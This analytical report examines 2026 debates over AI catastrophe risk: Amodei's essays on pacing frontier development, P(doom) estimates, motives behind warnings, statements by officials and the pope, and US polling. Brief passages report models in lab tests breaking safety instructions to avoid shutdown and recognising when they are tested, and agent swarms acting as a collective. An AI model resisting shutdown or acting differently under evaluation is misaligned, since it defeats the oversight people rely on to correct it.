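Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had long described the dangers of AI while rejecting a slowdown. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he set out the risks at length and expressed a deep belief in "our ability to prevail". At the time, he considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI regardless.

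On September 12, Amodei changed his position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the July incidents, in which he saw a swarm of AI agents acting like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could probably repair that damage, so his argument for irreversible harm depends on his further claim that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

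By "pacing" Amodei does not mean halting. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
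3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He still thought the 2023 pause would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. This argument is fair for laboratory work but less convincing for his second and third steps, because governments could have started on treaties and inspections in 2023 without waiting for a dangerous model.

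Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

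In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, it would probably also take an international agreement, which the essay mentions only sparingly.

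### Why lists of P(doom) figures mislead

Several websites list well-known people's P(doom) estimates as if everyone had answered the same question. By November, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported new estimates he gave as a private citizen. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Comparing these estimates with Hubinger's shows how much such lists leave out.

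| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | none stated |
| Christiano | about 10% | AI takeover | 1 year | none stated |
| Christiano | near 50% | AI takeover | 3 years | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | what he would tell governments |
| Hinton | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated | none stated |

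Hubinger and Christiano both give a figure of 10%, but Hubinger's covers a decade and Christiano's applies to each year. If the risk were spread evenly, Hubinger's figure would be about 1% a year, whereas a 10% risk every year would add up to 65% over the decade. The events differ too, since Hubinger's estimate is for AI killing everyone and Christiano's is for an AI takeover, which people could survive. Christiano evidently means something lasting, though, because *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it would be hard for humanity to recover".

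Christiano's two figures, given within a week of each other, are consistent. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, and he had said the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Qualifications such as the time period are easily lost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and gives no period.

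An estimate of AI risk can depend even more on the event chosen than on the period. In April 2023, Christiano published estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Someone compiling P(doom) estimates could honestly list either number as his, although the second is more than twice the first. The second event is closer to what philosophers mean by an existential catastrophe.

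Hinton's two figures differ for another reason. He has said that the higher one is his own view, but that he usually gives a lower one because people whose opinions he takes seriously think the risk is smaller. Some people on these lists have adjusted their figures in this way and others haven't, but the lists don't show who has.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics say that frightening warnings from AI developers advertise a powerful product and encourage rules that large companies can manage but small ones can't. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2023 that some big technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

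The money at stake makes the suspicion reasonable. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds all companies equally keeps the leader ahead. Amodei promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Quartz had already described his January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

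Coxon answers that he gained nothing by "juicing up" Anthropic's value because he left before any of his shares vested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there four months and needed six for the shares to vest. He kept shares in OpenAI and could still profit if alarm makes AI companies look more valuable, but someone motivated by money would have stayed at Anthropic two more months.

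When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Most researchers who resign make no such visible sacrifice, which can draw doubts about their motives. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning and a plan to study poetry, PC Gamer joked that maybe his stock had just vested.

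Giving up money, as Coxon did, is good evidence that people mean what they say, but it is no evidence of whether the true figure is 1% or 50%.

The advertising theory also fits the history badly. Alan Turing had no AI product to sell when he predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, a prediction recalled in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Amodei and Christiano co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Coxon describes executives who sound more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were a sales pitch. After talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, VandeHei and Allen found them "increasingly spooked", though readers cannot check those conversations.

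Some warnings also go against what the speaker had been arguing for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a leading advocate of faster AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the July incidents he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. He also paused some of OpenAI's training. Because he had argued for speed, his warning deserves more weight than the same statement from a lifelong pessimist.

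The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anybody to be lying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. A company with thousands of employees can comply with that more easily than a new one. The conflict of interest is clearest over open-weights models, which anyone can download. Willison (2026) describes a letter in their favour that Anthropic did not sign. In its response, the company warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's product whether or not it made anyone safer. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weights models.

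Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the company in the lead should not be setting the pace for everyone else. This seems right, and it is an objection to who makes the rules rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

The training delay is better evidence of sincerity than either of Amodei's essays, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. The evidence is imperfect, since the delay was also meant to guard the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. Nolan mentions that either company must publish a prospectus describing its risks before it can sell shares to the public. That document may be worth comparing with the essays, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus.

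### Who profits from reassurance

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use for training. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he complained that well-respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories, and said companies asking governments for more regulation have conflicted motives. Huang also has a conflict of interest, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments limited training.

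Yann LeCun was still dismissing talk of an AI takeover in October. He now has a start-up developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors come to see those models as a dead end. But he held much the same opinion for years while working at Meta, so money is a poor explanation for his optimism, as it is for Turing's pessimism.

Some people oppose a slowdown because they expect AI to progress more slowly than supporters of a slowdown do, not because they are more willing to take risks. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the July statement want AI to go fast, but the speed they imagine is fairly modest. Many of the signatories would accept that speed. They are worried about much faster progress, which their opponents don't expect at all.

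Researchers who think their work on AI is safe have no reason to resign from it, so the fact that nobody has given up a fortune to say AI is safe doesn't count against the optimists. It is fairer to compare people who resign to warn about AI with optimists who don't depend on AI sales for their living, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton.

The reassurances that need the most scrutiny come from the same companies as the warnings. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can also be worse when these models don't. The executives' claim is convenient for companies that want to keep building, and following intentions most of the time is weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare, irreversible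 failure.

Amodei's claim that people can make the risks "very small" has the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei gives no figure, and less than three months earlier Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had said that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but the people making that judgment would have the most to lose by stopping.

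## What politicians, officials and religious leaders say

Politicians and religious leaders usually have less money at stake in AI than the people who build it, but they have other reasons to choose their words carefully. A senator needs votes, and the head of the United Nations needs 193 governments to keep talking to each other. Their speeches show what they want done and what they think an audience will accept, but are poor evidence of what they privately believe. Few of them have worked on AI, so even their sincere beliefs reveal little about the size of the risk.

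Politicians, officials and religious leaders repeatedly make four claims: people could permanently lose control of AI, nobody understands AI well enough to develop it this fast, the danger is what people will do with it, and fear of AI is the greater danger. Many make more than one, but what they ask for depends heavily on which one they stress.

### Losing control for good

Heads of government seldom talk about losing control of AI permanently. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, did so in a speech at the Royal Society in October 2023. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most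 capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The leaders at Bletchley also asked for a regular review of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has a chapter on losing control of AI, but the forewords by British and Indian ministers do not mention the subject. Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

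Senator Bernie Sanders told an interviewer in 2025 that very knowledgeable people feared humans would not be able to control AI, and that this was not science fiction. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Governments normally let companies sell a product and tighten the rules when something goes wrong, so a ban in advance makes most sense for people who think the harm would be permanent.

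The magazine Reason objected to the bill in November, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The headline points to a real difficulty, because a ban would have to apply before superintelligence exists, and a ban on its precursors could easily cover systems that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders had again urged a pause and a ban. The bill has not become law.

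In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework that lists, among future risks, AI systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it must remain safe and controllable. But a government plan from August 2025 aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. China's leaders seem to be responding to the risk of losing control by writing standards rather than slowing down.

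### What the UN's scientists found

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to give every government the same evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. In their preliminary report, published on July 1, they wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

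The panel's reasons for this were that capable models could help novices commit fraud, attack computers or misuse biotechnology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. The panel also noted that AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and so make control harder. The panel gave no probability of catastrophe.

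Two passages in the report concern irreversibility. In a discussion of how to govern under uncertainty, the panel wrote that "mistakes are not always reversible", without specifying which mistakes. In the other passage, it wrote that once a model's weights are released for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw access. This is the panel's firmest claim about irreversibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor also accept it. The panel rated developers' ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none". For models that companies keep on their own computers, it rated that ability as the highest available, but still insufficient. It did not find that releasing a model's weights would lead to permanent harm.

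News reports made the panel's finding sound stronger than it was. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed to the panel a warning that there is no guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That warning came from Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, who said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause such harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. The report itself makes the narrower claim that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. The other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, also went further than the report when she spoke of risks "to our species".

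The difference matters because "nobody can guarantee it won't happen" is a very weak claim about probability. It is true of both a 50% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. It becomes a strong argument for caution only if the harm would be permanent and there are affordable ways to reduce the risk.

The UN's own explainer, Dickinson's *AI explained*, softened the panel's finding that reliable methods of control are already missing. It lists loss of control as one of six worries, between mental health and environmental damage, and describes the concern as AI that "could become harder to monitor and govern".

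The panel wrote that its report represents a broad consensus, though individual members may not agree with every point. The report is decent evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree to call a catastrophe possible, but it doesn't indicate whether they agree on how likely one is.

### An experiment without a plan

António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, mostly bases his argument on how little is known about AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he summed up the UN's message as "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence," SpaceDaily reported. Five months later, he had some of that evidence in the Independent Scientific Panel's findings, and he urged governments to act on it. "Do not wait," he told them, adding, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific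 Panel* (2026).

Guterres's fullest statement is a speech to governments in Geneva on July 6. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that an experiment was being run on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He said that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for machines that decide. He also warned that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", but did not say which lines. He did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and he told his audience that the choice was not between "faith in AI or fear of it".

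The UN secretary-general also used AI developers' September warnings to support his case. On September 16, he echoed the concern of people on the front lines that AI "is racing ahead of our understanding", AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

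Reports of that summit differ on how much Guterres asked for. allAfrica, republishing the UN's own news service, reported that he wanted countries to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) says he wanted safeguards in place by then. In The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. None of these reports includes a call to halt AI development.

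Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" against grave harm, including mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). He would let development resume once the rules exist, which assumes that good enough rules are possible, whereas Sanders would forbid superintelligence altogether. "Grave harm" also covers far more than permanent harm, so a person could agree with Van Hollen while expecting society to recover from anything AI might do.

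### What people will do with it

Many officials worry more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and co-chair of the Geneva meeting, said that AI in "the wrong hands" could serve coercion and propaganda and undermine democratic structures, as quoted by Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Whether such damage lasts depends on whether AI makes those who misuse it harder to remove from power, as with the entrenched regimes in the first section.

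The Elders' declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (March 2026) makes a similar case about a wider range of issues. Its 16 signatories are five former presidents and prime ministers and 11 others, mostly researchers. They single out weapons, human rights and the environment for urgent action. They reject the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, and insist that nothing about AI's development is inevitable. The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once, to describe biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

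The declaration does not mention extinction or losing control of AI, even though three of its signatories, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. A joint declaration contains only what every signatory can accept, and some of these signatories, such as Kate Crawford, work mainly on the harm AI already does to people and the environment. The omission therefore does not mean that the three have changed their minds.

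These bodies also have people in common. Bengio and Ressa co-chair the UN panel and signed the Elders' declaration, and Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*. Russell, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who had been senior advisers on the safety report, signed the declaration too. The three documents are therefore only partly independent. However, the report's advisers also included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

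Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On October 30 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to apply them are missing. Catholic World News reported the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

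*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note the Vatican issued in January 2025, before Leo became pope, used the phrase "existential risk" in a passage about weapons. The pope's worry therefore overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI, but he objects to people handing moral decisions to machines whether or not the machines would decide badly. His objection does not depend on AI systems turning on their owners.

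Guterres takes his firmest position on weapons. In Geneva he called machines that choose and kill targets without human control "morally repugnant" and said international law must ban them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covers his speech to the Security Council on November 24, in which he called putting AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". Nuclear war is one of the few harms from AI that almost everyone would agree could be irreversible, and AI could contribute to it without being superintelligent. But the General Assembly barred the UN's scientific panel from studying military AI, so the panel cannot inform governments about these dangers.

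### Left behind for good

Many governments outside the United States and China fear a different permanent harm, that of being left behind. Tammsaar said that developing countries worry about AI advancing so fast that "they may not be able to recover and to catch up". Guterres said in Geneva that the longer the world waits, the more entrenched the control of the most advanced systems by a few companies and countries becomes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%.

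This claim about irreversibility leads to different demands. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more to build AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also wanted shared regional pools of the chips that run AI.

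People who fear losing control of AI generally want less computing power devoted to it, or at least less at the frontier, while people who fear exclusion want more in more places. A leader who calls AI's effects "irreversible" at the UN may therefore well be asking for more AI. The two groups' aims can be compatible, since a slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would give everyone else time to catch up.

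### Fear as the greater danger

On February 11, 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about opportunity, and he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He attributed the dangers he did see to people, warning that regulators could kill a young industry and that hostile governments could use AI for censorship and surveillance. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

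Three months after the Paris speech, Vance sounded less dismissive in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He said he had read the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in which AI may escape human control. When Douthat raised the idea of a pause, Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. A person can make that argument while taking the risk seriously, and Sunak's government could have said much the same.

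The Trump administration's policy since then has been less one-sided than the speech. In June 2025 it removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later its AI Action Plan promised to remove regulation, but also recommended researching how to control AI systems and testing frontier models for threats to national security. In September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. Trump was still playing down the risk that month, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

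Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the September warnings at a defence conference on September 10, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said Jacob Coxon's post had combined several fears, including fear of data centres and of change, in "one well-written tweet".

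Michael may be right about why the post spread. People who dislike data centres probably did share it. But neither this nor Anthropic's planned share sale has any bearing on whether Coxon's warning was correct.

Michael's remedies were the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government. These are reasonable for harms that companies can notice and correct. But customers who respond to a bad product by buying elsewhere can't undo irreversible damage it has already caused. Michael would need to argue that AI cannot cause such damage, and he did not do so in the reported remarks.

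Michael also had a stake in the matter, because he leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster and had helped run its negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military use. The talks failed, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a judge in California ruled in its favour, but a second case was still before the appeals court in Washington when Michael spoke. He told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. The military needed software for "all lawful purposes", he said, "in an unconstrained way".

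### Boxes, genies and doors

Formal statements rarely mention Pandora's box. Guterres's Geneva speech and the Elders' declaration do not include it, and the UN panel did not use it. This is unsurprising, because the plagues in the story have already escaped, and an official who wants governments to act can hardly tell them that it is too late.

The genie metaphor is more common in debate. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put "this genie in the bottle", meaning that AI was already spreading around the world and nobody would stop it. He was describing the spread of AI as irreversible, but he did not claim that its effects were unknown or that the harm would be permanent, and he went on to discuss how to regulate it. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency at the same hearing, but Congress did not create one.

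"The door is still open," Guterres said in Geneva of the chance to govern AI. "But it will not stay open long." His image works the opposite way to Pandora's box, because the disaster comes when the door closes. Elsewhere in the speech, though, he made both of the claims that people usually mean by the box. He spoke of an unplanned experiment, which implies that the consequences are unknown, and of lines that nobody can uncross, which implies that they are irreversible. He followed this with a request for common safety standards, a pledge on children's safety and a proposed fund for poorer countries, all of which assume that people can still shape what AI does.

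### Counting the mentions

Leaders talk about AI far more than they used to. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's high-level week of the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. If each spoke for a different member state, that is about 70% of the membership. Guterres recalls that in 2017 only he and two others "even uttered the words", so the 2017 figure may include leaders who mentioned AI without raising a concern. Excluding them would make the increase at least as large.

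Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 75 countries and found a ninefold rise since 2016. The rise shows that AI has become an ordinary subject for politicians. But the count does not separate fear of permanent harm from worry about jobs, deepfakes or falling behind, and a politician who praised AI's benefits to farmers would add to it as much as one who warned of its dangers.

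By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign's statement warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. The parliamentarians' support is evidence that this fear has become respectable in politics, because they chose to put their names to it. But ControlAI recruited them one by one, so the total partly reflects the group's effort, and it does not show how many declined.

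### Words and commitments

The texts that governments and legislators have put forward vary greatly in what they would require.

| Text | Who backed it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on understanding the risks; nothing binding |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause, if it became law |
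| Trump's agreement with AI executives, September 2026 | Several leading companies | Mainly self-regulation |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | The Barbados summit | More investment in AI capacity in poorer countries |

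The text with the fewest commitments has drawn the broadest support, just as company leaders signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Even the Paris Call, which sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, attracted only six countries, including France and Canada. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two of the companies whose staff had warned of extinction were more willing to promise outside testing than the governments of the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

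A government's refusal to sign is hard to interpret. The government may think the risk is small, distrust the host, or expect rivals to cheat. Vance's question about China would justify refusing even for someone very worried about AI. Signing is almost as hard to interpret when the text requires nothing of its signatories.

What officials will sacrifice for a position is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. The Pentagon gave up a leading supplier rather than accept that supplier's limits, so Michael evidently meant what he said about unconstrained use. No government has yet made a comparable sacrifice for caution by halting its own frontier AI development, even where leaders have warned of catastrophe. Those leaders may not believe their own warnings, or they may see no use in stopping alone. Guterres's proposed framework is meant to remove the second reason, but he leaves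 office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade governments to write it.

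## Polls of the American public

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and were before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In 2026 polls, the share who see AI as a threat to humanity's survival was 27%, 63%, 73% or 78%, depending on the question. Yet few voters name AI among their most important issues.

### Concern since 2021

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The latest answers, in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), come from 3,488 adults surveyed between June 22 and 28.

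| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| More concerned, ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More concerned, ages 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

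Almost all of the rise from 37% to 52% happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The national figure has barely changed since, although AI has improved greatly.

Overall concern has held steady, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Younger people may be thinking of their careers, since 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

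Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who is frustrated with customer service chatbots could both say they are more concerned.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In the 2026 report, only 9% said more good, and 52% said equal amounts of each. Pew's surveys show no such dip in 2025. In both series, national opinion is about where it was in 2023, but adults under 30 have become much more negative. In Gallup's data, the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

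The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviews mostly the same people each time, which makes short-term changes easier to detect. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a wave from February and March with one from June and July, and 1,241 people took part in both. The share who expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error. The share expecting a positive effect went from 17% to 18%. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The survey could therefore detect a large change of opinion, but it found none in people's general outlook on AI.

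### What "likely", "some risk" and "concerned" count

In a poll by the online magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In September, Public First polled Americans for Politico on how large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that it could, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that 15% saw a risk but not a large one, and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% did not answer.

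Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
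| Politico | September 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least significant | 37% |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | the same adults | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | the same adults | There is some risk, however small | 78% |
| Quinnipiac | released September 30 | adults, by telephone | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

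The same opinion can lead to different answers depending on how a poll words its question. Someone who agrees with the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey that there is a 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad would not call extinction likely, but might well call the risk moderate and could truthfully say they are very concerned. The 27% and the 73% are therefore compatible, and neither is the "true" share of Americans who fear extinction.

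Journalists have a lot of freedom in summarising a scale like Politico's. Sputnik counted the 15% who saw only a small risk among the 78% who think AI might destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, grouped the same people with those who saw no risk and reported that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The two figures add up to 100% only by coincidence, because both include these people and both leave out a different 15% of the sample. The headlines from Landymore ("terrified") and Common Dreams ("fear") also go beyond the poll, since this question was about the size of a risk, not people's feelings.

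Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat people with no opinion. About 15% of Politico's respondents gave no answer on the size of the risk, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's on survival. Among those who answered, 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll and 74% were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll. The match is partly luck, because the questions differ, but it suggests that the ten-point gap between the headline figures is not a real disagreement.

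"Concerned" is ambiguous in a way that "likely" is not. People may be reporting either how worried they are, given how probable they think the event is, or how bad the event would be if it happened. Almost anyone could be concerned about human extinction in the second sense.

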